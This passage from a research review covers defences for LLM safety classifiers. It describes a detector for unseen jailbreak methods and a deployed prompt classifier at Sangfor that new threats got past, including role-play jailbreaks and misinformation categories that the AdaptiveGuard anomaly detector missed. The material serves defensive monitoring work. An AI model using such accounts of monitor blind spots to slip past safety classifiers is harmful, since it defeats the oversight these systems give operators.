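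Distances between activations can also help detect that the attacks have changed. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) measure how far each incoming attack lies from every known attack method. Their detector averages the evidence over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm if even the best-fitting known method fits poorly three times in a row. It detected 46% of unseen methods, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 65%.

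Adding either version to an existing detector raised the share of originally successful jailbreaks that it caught by 7 to 10 percentage points. Part of that gain comes from the system sending every later prompt in the stream for stricter review after an alarm. The method also needs labelled examples of the known attacks.

### Drift in a live product

Much of the newer research on drift in safety classifiers still simulates the drift. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), for example, adds one new category of harm at a time to recorded traffic and notes that drift in live use remains untested.

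*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier deployed at the end of March 2026 to screen prompts and answers at Sangfor, a Chinese security company whose staff co-wrote the paper. By June, 15 kinds of threat had appeared that it handled badly. On the six that the researchers examined, the launch version's F1 scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.84. They picked threats that were getting past the classifier, so these scores don't show how much its overall accuracy fell.

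The launch version caught 97% of a new group of role-play jailbreaks but also flagged 67% of the benign prompts in that test. It caught only 43% of harmful requests for help with gambling. Retraining raised F1 to at least 0.96 on each of the six threats. Each round of retraining took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours for people to confirm the threat and prepare at least 30 examples. Language models then generated the training data from those examples. The process worked for 14 of the 15 threats.

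Three of the six threats were new categories of harmful content written in ordinary language, without a jailbreak. Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, which updates itself when prompts look unusual. AdaptiveGuard detected nothing unusual in two of the three categories, both of them kinds of misinformation, so it never updated for them. Its F1 score on one of these was 0.19, slightly below the score of Sangfor's launch version.

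Sangfor's system uses a distance score only to choose which conversations people should review. It measures how far each conversation's meaning is from the training data, groups the most distant conversations, and sends any group of 30 or more to analysts, who judge whether it is a new harm, harmless drift or noise.
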